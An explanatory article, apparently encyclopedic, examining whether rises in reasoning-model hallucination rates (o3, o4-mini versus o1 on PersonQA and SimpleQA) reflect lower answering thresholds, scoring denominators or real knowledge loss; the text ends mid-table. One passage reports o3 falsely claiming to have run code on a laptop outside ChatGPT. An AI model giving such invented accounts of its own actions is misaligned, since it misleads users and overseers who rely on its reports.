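# Whether reasoning-model hallucination increases are measurement artifacts

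## The reported rise and what "artifact" could mean

In language models, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement given as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a typical case in which a widely used chatbot was asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers behind the work, and gave three different dates, all wrong. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, usually through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards outputs that score well. OpenAI released an early example, o1, in 2024 and its successors, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025.

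Some early results fitted the expectation that reasoning models would hallucinate less because they can check themselves along the way. OpenAI's SimpleQA test has about four thousand factual questions with short answers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined to answer more often than the ordinary models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because they could use their reasoning to recognize what they did not know. But o3, a later reasoning model, hallucinated at twice the rate of o1 on one of OpenAI's own tests. Whether that doubling reflects a change in the model or a quirk of the measurement depends on what one counts.

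A factual question with a single right answer can end in three ways. The model answers correctly, it answers wrongly, or it abstains, which means that it gives no specific answer ("I don't know"). Benchmarks often label an abstention "not attempted". Take an invented model that faces 100 questions. It answers 60 of them, 48 correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on the other 40. Four numbers describe the result:

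- The attempt rate, the share of all questions that the model answers, is 60%.
- Accuracy, right answers as a share of all questions, is 48%.
- The overall error rate, wrong answers as a share of all questions, is 12%.
- The error rate among attempted, wrong answers as a share of the questions the model answered, is 12 out of 60, or 20%.

The overall error rate is the attempt rate multiplied by the error rate among attempts (0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12). A published "hallucination rate" may be either the overall rate (12%) or the rate among attempts (20%).

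All of this concerns factuality, or whether a claim is true. Some benchmarks instead test whether a document supplied with the question supports the claim. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* that a true statement still counts as unsupported if it comes from outside the document.

### The figures and how people read them

OpenAI reported its safety tests of o3 and o4-mini in a system card dated April 16, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The card includes results on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an in-house set of questions about people drawn from publicly available facts.

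| Test | Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

OpenAI described accuracy as whether the model answered correctly and the hallucination rate as "how often the model hallucinated", but did not state the denominator. If both rates were shares of attempted questions, they would add up to about 1 for each model. On PersonQA, they add up to 0.63 for o1 and 0.92 for o3. Most likely, both are shares of all questions and the remainder consists of abstentions, in which case o3 answered far more PersonQA questions than o1 did.

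OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its size, since smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. It said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" than o1, and so makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones, but that understanding the cause would take more research. It called the effect minor on SimpleQA and more pronounced on PersonQA. It also warned that figures for live models such as o1 come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch.

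Press coverage repeated the PersonQA rates but mostly left out the accuracy row. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* was fairly sober and included OpenAI's remark about more claims. TechSpot described a reversal of the trend that had defined AI progress in recent years. The Week's *AI hallucinations are getting worse* extended the claim to reasoning models from several companies and added that no one knew why. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting smarter, but its hallucinations are spiraling* reported that hallucinations "mushroomed" to 51% for o3 on SimpleQA, but omitted o1's 44% on the same test. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents also logged the figures, under the heading *OpenAI's New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025).

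Not everyone agreed. On April 21 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quoted the card's hallucination section and called the move from 0.16 to 0.33 interesting, but doubted that it was interesting enough "to produce dozens of headlines". As far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA, including its size. The version of the card he quoted had no SimpleQA rows, so the first readers saw only the test with the largest jump. An OpenAI spokesperson, whom The Week quotes from the New York Times, denied that hallucinations are "inherently more prevalent in reasoning models" but conceded the higher rates in o3 and o4-mini. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) quotes Tim Sanders, an executive fellow at Harvard Business School, as saying that o3 would hallucinate more because "it's going to take more swings at the plate".

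Figures in the same press reports give the spokesperson's denial some support. Techzine reported PersonQA hallucination rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5, both ordinary models, and TechSpot reported 14.8% for the small reasoning model o3-mini. Two reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, therefore had lower rates than both ordinary models, and o3, at 33%, was about level with GPT-4o. The card documented a rise from one reasoning model to the next, but PersonQA alone gives rather poor support to the broader claim that reasoning models as a class hallucinate more.

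Researchers have since tested the broader claim many times without settling it. Hu, Gu and colleagues wrote in a January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, that growing evidence points to more hallucination in reasoning models, but that researchers still disagree about models that have gone through the complete training recipe. On *PhantomBench*, a benchmark from June 2026, reasoning models also hallucinated at higher rates than non-reasoning ones. They abstained more readily on questions about whether something exists but did substantially worse on the other types of prompt.

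In an October 2026 survey, Yu and colleagues set a stricter test. They looked for any comparison in which one specified change to a model improved its reasoning and lowered its factual reliability while everything else stayed fixed, and found none among 58 sources. They do not conclude that the harm is absent. Most studies compare whole systems that differ in training data, rewards and much else, so it is impossible to tell which difference caused the harm. Comparing o3 with o1 has the same weakness.

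### What a rise can consist of

People who call the rise an artifact and people who call it real are often talking about different things. At least five events can raise a reported hallucination rate.

- Chance, or a changed test. A model that faces a few hundred questions will score a little differently on another few hundred, and a developer may revise the questions, the grader or the model behind a name. For o4-mini on SimpleQA, OpenAI reported 20% right and 79% wrong in April 2025, then 24% and 75% in September. A shift of four points under the same model name gives a rough sense of how much scores can drift.
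- A different scoring rule. The invented model above has a hallucination rate of 12% or 20%, depending on the denominator. Set one report's 12% beside another's 20% and a "rise" appears although the model has given exactly the same answers.
- A lower answering threshold. The threshold is the confidence above which a model answers instead of abstaining. If it drops, the model answers questions that it used to leave alone, and gets many of them wrong.
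- Less knowledge, or worse recall. The model no longer has a fact, never had it, or fails to retrieve it. OpenAI's explanation for o4-mini is of this kind.
- More invention. The model makes up things that no gap in its knowledge called for. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, recorded o3 claiming to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer, as TechSpot relates. The model could not have done this.

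By any definition, a rise that comes from chance, a changed test or a different scoring rule is an artifact, because the model's behavior can stay the same, while one that comes from lost knowledge or added invention is real. "Invention" here implies nothing about motive. Yu and colleagues insist that a false statement, even a persistent one, does not establish an intent to deceive. Short-answer tests such as PersonQA are also poorly suited to catching stories like the MacBook one, because their questions are about the world and not about what the model has just done.

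The answering threshold is where the disagreement lies.

### Why the threshold is the crux

Suppose a model attaches a confidence *p* to its best answer and gives that answer whenever *p* exceeds a threshold *t*. Lowering *t* makes the model answer questions on which it used to abstain. If its confidence is roughly accurate, each added answer is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so right and wrong answers both become more frequent even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

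In the invented example, a lower threshold might lead the model to answer 30 more questions, 12 correctly and 18 wrongly. It would then have answered 90 questions, 60 correctly and 30 wrongly. Accuracy would rise from 48% to 60%, and the overall error rate from 12% to 30%. The error rate among attempted questions would also rise, from 20% to 33%, because the added questions are the ones the model was least sure of. Dividing errors by attempts therefore does not remove the threshold's effect on the score.

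From o1 to o3, right answers on PersonQA rose by 12 points and wrong answers by 17, which fits this pattern. This is only suggestive, because a model that had learned some new facts and also become more prone to making things up could produce the same numbers.

Comparisons between other models show how much abstention alone can matter. OpenAI compared o4-mini with the later gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. Their accuracy was nearly equal, at 24% and 22%, but o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and was wrong on 75%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and was wrong on 26%. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to describe people, places and other entities, reports a similar result. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a fitting description 38.80% of the time, but their hallucination rates were 30.00% and 58.67% because they abstained at different rates.

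Neither pair isolates the threshold completely. A model that only guessed more often should get a few more answers right, so equal accuracy at very different attempt rates may mean that the model that attempts more knows slightly less, or that guesses on such questions are almost never right. In OpenAI's birthday example, a blind guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A benchmark that counts only right answers still rewards that guess over "I don't know", which is one reason a developer optimizing for scores might end up with a low threshold without intending to.

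Psychologists typically separate the two components using signal detection theory, which they developed to study perceptual judgments under uncertainty. The theory distinguishes sensitivity (how well someone tells one kind of case from another) from the criterion (how much evidence they need before they respond). *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies this distinction to hallucination, where a model may go wrong because it lacks the knowledge or because its criterion for answering is too liberal.

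*AgentAbstain* (2026) puts numbers on this for AI agents, which carry out tasks and sometimes ought to decline. Let *H* be the share of should-abstain tasks on which an agent does abstain, and *F* the share of should-act tasks on which it wrongly abstains. With *z* converting a proportion into its position on the standard normal curve, the two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

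A higher d′ means the agent discriminates better between the two kinds of task, and a higher c means it leans further toward acting. From one generation of DeepSeek's models to the next, d′ barely moved, from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in c was 0.14 to 0.41, so chance is an unlikely explanation. These results concern decisions to act, not answers to factual questions, but they show that a new model generation can become more inclined to act without getting worse at distinguishing when acting is appropriate.

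Such pure cases may be the exception. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, both measures rose in the same tests, d′ from 1.37 to 1.78 and c from 0.13 to 0.47. The newer model discriminated better and was also quicker to act. Shifting only the criterion on purpose is also difficult. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested whether temperature, the parameter that controls how random a model's word choices are, might shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. The experiment used three models on factual questions at seven temperature settings, and temperature changed both measures.

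If the whole of o3's rise did come from a lower threshold for answering, it should count as an artifact for someone asking whether reasoning training damages a model's store of facts. The facts would be intact, and the score would have gone up because the model attempted harder questions. Sanders's remark about swings at the plate makes sense as an answer to that question. But the same rise should count as real for someone asking how often users are told something false, because users now get 30 wrong answers where they used to get 12, usually with nothing to show which answers are uncertain.

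The two readings also imply different remedies. If the model has lost knowledge, the remedy is better training data, a larger model or access to a search engine. If its threshold for answering is too low, the remedy is training or scoring that penalizes wrong answers more than abstentions, though this will also suppress some right answers. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93% of the questions, which is cautious enough to severely limit a model's usefulness. OpenAI has sided with the user's reading. Its September 2025 comparison held that errors are worse than abstentions and counted all of o4-mini's wrong answers as hallucinations, including any that came from guessing.

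## Answering more questions

OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall. On a short-answer test such as PersonQA, this means that o3 answered more of the questions. The two figures OpenAI published for each model are enough to estimate roughly how much of the rise in hallucinations this explains.

With *N* questions, *C* right answers and *W* wrong ones, the overall error rate is the attempt rate multiplied by the error rate among attempted:

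W/N = (C + W)/N × W/(C + W)

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tests ways of making models decline questions they would get wrong. It reports W/N as its "Hallucination Rate" and, separately, W/(C + W) as the error rate among answered questions. A model's W/N can rise because it answers more questions, because a larger share of its answers are wrong, or both.

### Splitting the PersonQA rise

If both PersonQA figures are shares of all questions, o1 answered 63 of every 100 questions and got 16 wrong, while o3 answered 92 and got 33 wrong. o3 therefore attempted more questions and also had a higher error rate on those it attempted, 36% compared with 25% for o1.

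To divide the 17-point rise between them, hold one factor still while the other moves. If attempts go from 63% to 92% at o1's error rate of 25%, the overall error rate rises by about 7 points, which leaves 10 for the higher error rate. At o3's error rate of 36%, the extra attempts account for about 10 points and leave 7. Neither order has a better claim than the other, so a reasonable compromise is to average them:

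rise = (change in attempt rate × average error rate among attempted) + (change in error rate among attempted × average attempt rate)

17 points ≈ (0.29 × 0.306) + (0.105 × 0.775) ≈ 9 points + 8 points

The 8 points that remain after the 9 points of artifact could also arise without any real deterioration. The error rate among attempted questions is an average over the questions a model answered, and o3 answered many that o1 did not.

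Suppose that o3 repeated o1's results exactly on the 63 questions that o1 answered, and then answered 29 more, 12 correctly and 17 wrongly. The first 63 answers would be 25% wrong and the extra 29 would be 59% wrong, so 36% of all 92 answers would be wrong, which is o3's published result. In this scenario, o3's recall is no worse than o1's, and a lower answering threshold alone produces the whole rise, including the 8 points that looked like worse recall.

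The 41% figure seems plausible for such answers, because they should be right less often than the answers o1 was willing to give, which were right 75% of the time. This assumes that the model's confidence carries information about whether it is right. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, tested this by asking models the same question 100 times and comparing the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. For o1-preview the two roughly matched, although models consistently overstated their confidence when asked to give it as a percentage. The paper did not test o3 or use PersonQA, but its result makes it more believable that a model of o1's generation would decline its weakest answers first.

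A lower threshold for answering cannot explain o4-mini's drop in accuracy on PersonQA. A model that only lowers its threshold keeps the right answers it already had, so its accuracy shouldn't fall. But o4-mini answered 84 questions per hundred against o1's 63 and got only 36 right against o1's 47, so o1 correctly answered at least 11 questions per hundred that o4-mini did not. OpenAI's explanation that smaller models know less seems right, though incomplete. The accuracy of o3 rose, which is consistent with the threshold explanation.

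### What the totals cannot show

Passing that test is weak support, because very different changes in individual answers can produce the same totals. For example, o3 could get 7 of o1's 47 right answers wrong, repeat all 16 of o1's errors, and answer 29 more questions, 19 correctly and 10 wrongly. It would still end up with 59 right and 33 wrong. In that case o3 would have lost some facts and gained others, and its extra answers would be right 66% of the time. The totals are consistent with o3 getting anywhere from 0 to 33 of o1's 47 right answers wrong. A loss of 33 is absurd, but a loss of five or ten could not be detected from the totals.

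Settling the matter would require both models' responses to the same questions, each marked as right, wrong or abstained. OpenAI has not published these for PersonQA. Researchers have compared responses this way for single models at different reasoning settings. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that most new errors came from questions the model had previously declined. This result makes a lower threshold for answering a plausible explanation, but it is weak evidence about two separately trained models.

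Another useful experiment would make o1 answer the questions it normally declines. If o1 got about 59 of 92 attempted questions right, a difference in knowledge would explain little of the gap between the models. If it fell well short, o3 probably has more knowledge than o1, and some of o3's additional errors would need another explanation.

The estimate also depends on which o1 results are used for comparison. At o1's launch, OpenAI (2024) reported a PersonQA accuracy of 0.55 and a hallucination rate of 0.20 in the model's system card. In the April 2025 comparison, o1 scored 0.47 and 0.16. Its attempt rate had fallen from 75% to 63%, while its error rate among attempted questions had barely changed, from 27% to 25%. Compared with the launch figures, o3's hallucination rate is only 13 points higher, with about 5 points due to extra attempts and about 8 to the higher error rate. Only 24% of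 the extra answers would be right (4 of 17 percentage points). A lower threshold for answering could still produce the whole rise, but o3's extra guesses would have to be much weaker.

### Cautious models and their low rates

The PersonQA results in the o1 and o3-mini system cards allow a broader comparison with o3. The figures below are percentages, and the last two columns can be calculated from the first two if those are shares of all questions.

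| Model | Right | Wrong | Attempt rate | Error rate among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 30 | 80 | 38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 52 | 81 | 65 |
| o1 (at launch) | 55 | 20 | 75 | 27 |
| o1 (April 2025) | 47 | 16 | 63 | 25 |
| o1-mini | 20 | 27 | 47 | 58 |
| o3-mini | 22 | 15 | 37 | 41 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 92 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 84 | 57 |

o3 does not look unusual compared with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. When o3 answers, it is wrong about as often (36% against 38%), and its overall error rate is 3 points higher only because it answers more questions. o1 was the unusual model, both more cautious than GPT-4o and more reliable when it did answer. Much of the alarm about o3 came from comparing it with o1, which declined an unusually large share of the questions.

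The early reasoning models show the same caution on SimpleQA. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o declined 1.0% of the questions, o1-preview 9.2% and o1-mini 28.5%. Answering nearly every question is therefore not unique to reasoning models. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which uses a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, reports an attempt rate of 99.3% for both o3 and GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model.

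o3-mini's hallucination rate of 14.8%, the lowest of any model in the PersonQA comparisons, mostly reflects how few questions it answered. It is therefore weak evidence that o3-mini is more truthful or that reasoning models need not hallucinate more. OpenAI (2025) reported an accuracy of only 21.7% for o3-mini, which means it left about 63% of the questions unanswered. When it did answer, it was wrong 41% of the time, which is worse than o3. Abstention doesn't fully explain the low rate, since o3-mini was also wrong less often than o1-mini when it answered (41% against 58%).

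The hallucination rate rose more from o3-mini to o4-mini than from o1 to o3, the increase that made the headlines. It went from 15% to 48%, while the attempt rate went from 37% to 84%. By the averaged split, extra attempts account for about 23 of the 33 points, and the higher error rate among attempted questions accounts for about 10. If o4-mini repeated all of o3-mini's results, its additional answers would be right 30% of the time. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor performance to its small size, but o3-mini was also a small model and got fewer questions right. Limited knowledge explains why a small model cannot answer many questions correctly, but not why o4-mini attempted so many more of them than o3-mini did.

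### The missing denominator

All of these calculations assume that the published hallucination rate is a share of all questions. The o3 card does not confirm this, and OpenAI's description of PersonQA there as measuring "the model's accuracy on attempted answers" might suggest that the rates are instead shares of attempted questions.

However, the card uses nearly the same phrase for SimpleQA, where its meaning can be checked against other publications. Wei and colleagues report that o1-mini got 8.1% of all SimpleQA questions right and 63.4% wrong, which means it got 88.7% of the questions it attempted wrong. The o1 system card gives o1-mini a hallucination rate of 0.60, which is close to 63.4% and far from 88.7%.

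OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists SimpleQA hallucination rates of 0.26 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 0.75 for o4-mini. A month later, in *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI published the same two numbers as error rates that add up to 100% with accuracy and abstention, so they must be shares of all questions. The April SimpleQA figures for o3 and o4-mini are consistent with this. Accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 100% for o3 and 99% for o4-mini, as they should for models that answer almost every question. Haas and colleagues independently measured attempt rates of 99.3% for o3 and 96.5% for o4-mini on their version of the test.

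PersonQA appears in the same table as SimpleQA, under the same labels, so it would be strange if OpenAI had used a different rule for it. Nobody outside the company can confirm this, and it is worth working out what would change if the PersonQA hallucination rate were a share of attempted questions after all, with accuracy still a share of all questions. The attempt rate is then accuracy divided by (1 − hallucination rate):

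- For o1, 0.47/0.84 gives an attempt rate of 56% and an overall error rate of 9%.
- For o3, 0.59/0.67 gives an attempt rate of 88% and an overall error rate of 29%.

The error rate among attempted questions now doubles, from 16% for o1 to 33% for o3. Extra attempts account for about 8 points of the 20-point rise in the overall error rate, and the higher error rate on attempted questions accounts for about 12. This makes o3 look worse than before and o1 look more reliable.

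With either denominator, o3 answered about 30 more questions per hundred than o1 did, and if it otherwise repeated o1's results, around 40% of its extra answers would be right (12 out of 32, or 37%, with this denominator). A lower threshold for answering could therefore still produce the whole rise by itself. The near-even split between the effect of more attempts and the effect of more errors among attempted questions depends on the denominator, so it shouldn't be given too much weight.

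### Why SimpleQA barely moved

The attempt rates suggest why the error rate rose less on SimpleQA than on PersonQA. o1 declined only 9% of the questions on SimpleQA, compared with 37% on PersonQA. A model that starts answering every question therefore has much less room to add errors on SimpleQA.

The overall error rate on SimpleQA rose from 44% to 51% as the abstention rate fell from 9% to zero. The error rate among attempted questions rose from 48% to 51%. Under the same averaged split, about 4.5 points of the 7-point overall increase come from extra attempts and 2.5 from the higher error rate among attempted questions.

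If o3 also kept all of o1's results on SimpleQA, it would have added 2 right answers and 7 wrong ones per hundred questions. Its extra answers would be right 22% of the time, about half as often as on PersonQA. Because these numbers are small and OpenAI's table rounds them, the true figure could be anywhere between about 11% and 33%. SimpleQA is also harder by design. Wei and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models had got wrong, so it is unsurprising that o3 couldn't correctly answer most of the questions o1 declined.

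### A newer model that declines more

OpenAI's next small reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, attempted fewer questions than o4-mini in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, and its overall error rate was 49 percentage points lower. By the averaged split, about 33 of those points come from fewer attempts and 16 from a lower error rate on the questions it attempted.

OpenAI had an interest in this comparison because it made the company's new model look good, but two sets of outside results agree with it. One is from Haas and colleagues. The other is from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which tested both models on FACTS Parametric, 2,104 questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and which five open-weight models had all failed to answer correctly. Both outside sources refer to gpt-5-thinking-mini as GPT-5 mini, the name under which developers can access it. The figures below are percentages, and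 for the two outside tests the share of wrong answers follows from the published accuracies.

| Test | Model | Attempt rate | Right | Wrong | Error rate among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 99 | 24 | 75 | 76 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 mini | 48 | 22 | 26 | 54 |
| SimpleQA Verified | o4-mini | 97 | 23 | 74 | 76 |
| SimpleQA Verified | GPT-5 mini | 40 | 17 | 23 | 57 |
| FACTS Parametric | o4-mini | 90 | 20 | 69 | 77 |
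| FACTS Parametric | GPT-5 mini | 32 | 16 | 16 | 50 |

On each test, o4-mini answered 50 to 60 more questions per hundred than the newer GPT-5 mini but got only 2 to 6 more right. If we treat the difference as extra answers, as before, those answers were right 4% of the time on SimpleQA, 10% on SimpleQA Verified and 8% on FACTS Parametric. *KGHaluBench* reports similar caution on a fourth test, where GPT-5 mini declined 49.67% of the questions.

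The extra answers o4-mini gave on SimpleQA were right much less often than those o3 gave on PersonQA. By answering more questions on PersonQA, o3 gave perhaps 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, which some users might accept, depending on how heavily they count a wrong answer against a right one. On SimpleQA, o4-mini gave 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones, which hardly anyone would want. Both results would appear in a headline simply as a higher hallucination rate.

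The larger models show the same shift to a lesser degree. On FACTS Parametric, o3 declined 1.9% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Their accuracy was nearly equal, at 57.0% and 55.7%, but o3 was wrong on about 41% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 31%. Within a few months, OpenAI had partly reversed whatever made o3 so ready to answer, with little loss of accuracy.

### Abstention in the newest models

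Models still differ greatly in how readily they answer. In October 2026, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from primary research on the Arctic (*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*). Each question had four substantive options and a fifth that read "I abstain from answering". One version of each question included the correct answer, and in the other the researchers replaced it with another wrong option, so that abstaining was the only right response. Every model answered each version three times at high reasoning effort.

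When the correct answer was available, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Terra abstained on 0.0% of the questions, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol on 0.2% and ChatGPT Astra on 63.0%. The Gemini models abstained on about 6%, and the Claude models on 36% to 49%. All eight are recent models running at the same nominal effort, so neither the developer nor the use of reasoning determines how often a model abstains.

When the correct option was present, Astra got about 34% of the questions right and 3% wrong, while Sol got about 58% right and 42% wrong. These figures are approximate reconstructions from the published scores. Judged by overall error rate, Sol hallucinated about fourteen times as often as Astra, but its accuracy was also much higher. Beyond the 37% of questions that Astra answered, Sol's additional answers would be right a little under 40% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of the four options at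 random. Astra therefore missed a fair number of right answers by being cautious.

It is also unclear how well Astra chose which questions to decline. When Wilcox and colleagues removed the correct option, its abstention rate rose by only 11 points, to 74.1%, so it still picked a wrong option about a quarter of the time. Even so, this was the largest increase of any model, compared with an average of 5 points. Most of the abstentions therefore seem to reflect a general reluctance to answer rather than recognition that no option was right.

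The experiment has limits that matter for o3. An explicit option to abstain may invite more abstention than an open question does, and the researchers used a single prompt. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some of the supposedly correct options may be wrong. If so, a model that declined them was not being too cautious.

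## Making more claims in each answer

OpenAI says that o3 makes more claims. On a short-answer test, this means only that o3 attempts more questions, but in a biography or an explanation it can also mean that o3 puts more statements into each answer. PersonQA and SimpleQA ask for short answers, so the number of statements per answer probably has little to do with the jump from 16% to 33%. That number matters on long-form tests, where a model can make more errors per answer by writing more.

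### From an answer to a list of claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the method that most long-form tests now follow. They asked models for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages and scored the results in four steps:

1. Set aside the responses in which the model declined to answer.
2. Break each remaining biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that carry one piece of information each. A language model drafted these and human annotators revised them.
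3. Check each fact against the English Wikipedia and label it supported, not supported or irrelevant.
4. Divide the supported facts by all the facts in that biography, then average over the biographies.

Scoring whole sentences would be too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Its biographies contained 35 facts on average, and an average of 58% of the facts in each biography were supported. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge each fact.

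Because this method judges each fact separately, it can miss errors in how the facts fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that combines facts about different people named Dick Hanley as if they were one person. Wikipedia supports each fact, so the paragraph scores 100%, even though it would mislead readers.

LongFact covers more topics. Its questions, written by a language model, ask for detailed answers about particular objects (such as people or places) or broad concepts. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes LongFact's checker, SAFE, which splits an answer into facts and rewrites each one so that it stands alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title. SAFE then drops irrelevant facts, runs several Google searches on each of the others and decides whether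 the results support it.

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used the questions from both tests but its own checker. One copy of o3 lists the relevant claims in an answer, counting repeated claims once. In OpenAI's example, two sentences about Barack Obama yield six claims. Other copies take the claims in batches of ten, search the web up to three times for each claim, and mark it true, false or unsure. The published hallucination rate is the share of claims that are wrong.

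### The chance of at least one error

Suppose an answer contains *n* claims and each has the same probability *p* of being wrong. If the errors are independent, so that one wrong claim makes the next neither more nor less likely to be wrong, all *n* claims are right with probability (1 − p)^n, and

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* at 5%, an answer of 8 claims has a 34% chance of containing an error and an answer of 12 claims has a 46% chance. The longer answer scores worse on a test that counts flawed answers, even though its claims are equally reliable. Something similar happened in the first FActScore comparisons. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision (the share of facts that are supported), but GPT-4 wrote 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT wrote 37, so a GPT-4 biography would have contained around 60% more unsupported facts.

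Zhao and colleagues used biographies written by GPT-4o to test both of the formula's assumptions. The independence assumption held fairly well within an answer. The correlation between errors in neighboring facts was only about 0.1 and disappeared for facts farther apart. When they planted an error in the first sentence, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, 91.2% of the facts after it were correct, compared with 90.8% without the planted error.

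Errors cluster by subject, however. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. If half of all answers had no errors and the other half had a 10% error rate per claim, the average error rate would still be 5% per claim, but the chance of an error in a 12-claim answer would be 36% instead of 46%. The formula therefore tends to overstate how many answers contain an error, though answers with more claims are still more likely to contain one.

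The assumption that *p* is constant is shakier. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of about 100 to 500 words, precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% as length increased. If the number of facts per word stayed the same, about 10.5% of the facts in the extra 400 words were wrong, compared with 5.5% in a 100-word biography. The researchers attribute the drop to the model exhausting its most reliable knowledge and moving on to less certain details. Longer answers therefore add weaker claims, much as a lower answering threshold adds weaker answers, so measuring errors per claim does not completely remove the effect of length.

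More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported results on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. If "23% more likely to be correct" means 23% fewer errors per claim, the formula implies that GPT-5.5 made roughly a fifth to a quarter more claims, which is plausible.

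### ChatGPT conversations with browsing

The GPT-5 card makes a similar comparison for o3. OpenAI tested two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and its successor gpt-5-main, and two reasoning models, o3 and its successor gpt-5-thinking. The prompts were representative of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and all four models could search the web.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
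|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

o3 was as reliable as GPT-4o per claim but looked slightly worse per response. The formula cannot convert one column directly into the other, because the first counts both minor and major errors and the second counts only major ones. But it can estimate how often a single claim contained a major error.

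Counting both correct and incorrect claims, o3 made about 8.8 claims per response and GPT-4o about 7.8. If errors are independent, the second column implies that about 2.8% of o3's claims and 2.9% of GPT-4o's contained a major error. If o3 had made only as many claims as GPT-4o, about 20% of its responses would have contained a major error, which is no worse than GPT-4o. The extra claims can therefore explain the whole 1.4-point gap between the two models, although a gap that small might also be due to chance.

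The number of claims per response explains very little of the difference in error rates between o3 and gpt-5-thinking. The newer model made nearly as many correct claims per response, and only about one fewer claim in total. If it had made 8.8 claims per response, as o3 did, about 5.6% of its responses would have contained a major error instead of 4.8%, which is still a quarter of o3's share. A model can evidently write detailed answers with a much lower error rate than o3's.

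Shorter answers did help gpt-5-main. It made about 6.5 claims per response, compared with GPT-4o's 7.8. If it had made as many claims as GPT-4o, the share of its responses with a major error would have been closer to 14% than the reported 11.6%. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main had 44% fewer such responses than GPT-4o, but with equal numbers of claims the reduction would have been about a third. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, gave the larger response-level improvements, about 45% over GPT-4o and 80% over o3. The card also gives the per-claim reductions, 26% and 65%.

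### The gap without browsing

Conversations with browsing are a poor test of what a model remembers, because the model can look things up. OpenAI also ran the LongFact and FActScore questions with search turned off, and o3 no longer matched the ordinary models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) lists each model's percentage of incorrect claims.

| Model | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
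|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.1 | 1.8 | 10.9 |
| o3 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 23.5 |
| o4-mini | 3.0 | 8.9 | 38.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.0 | 2.8 | 7.3 |

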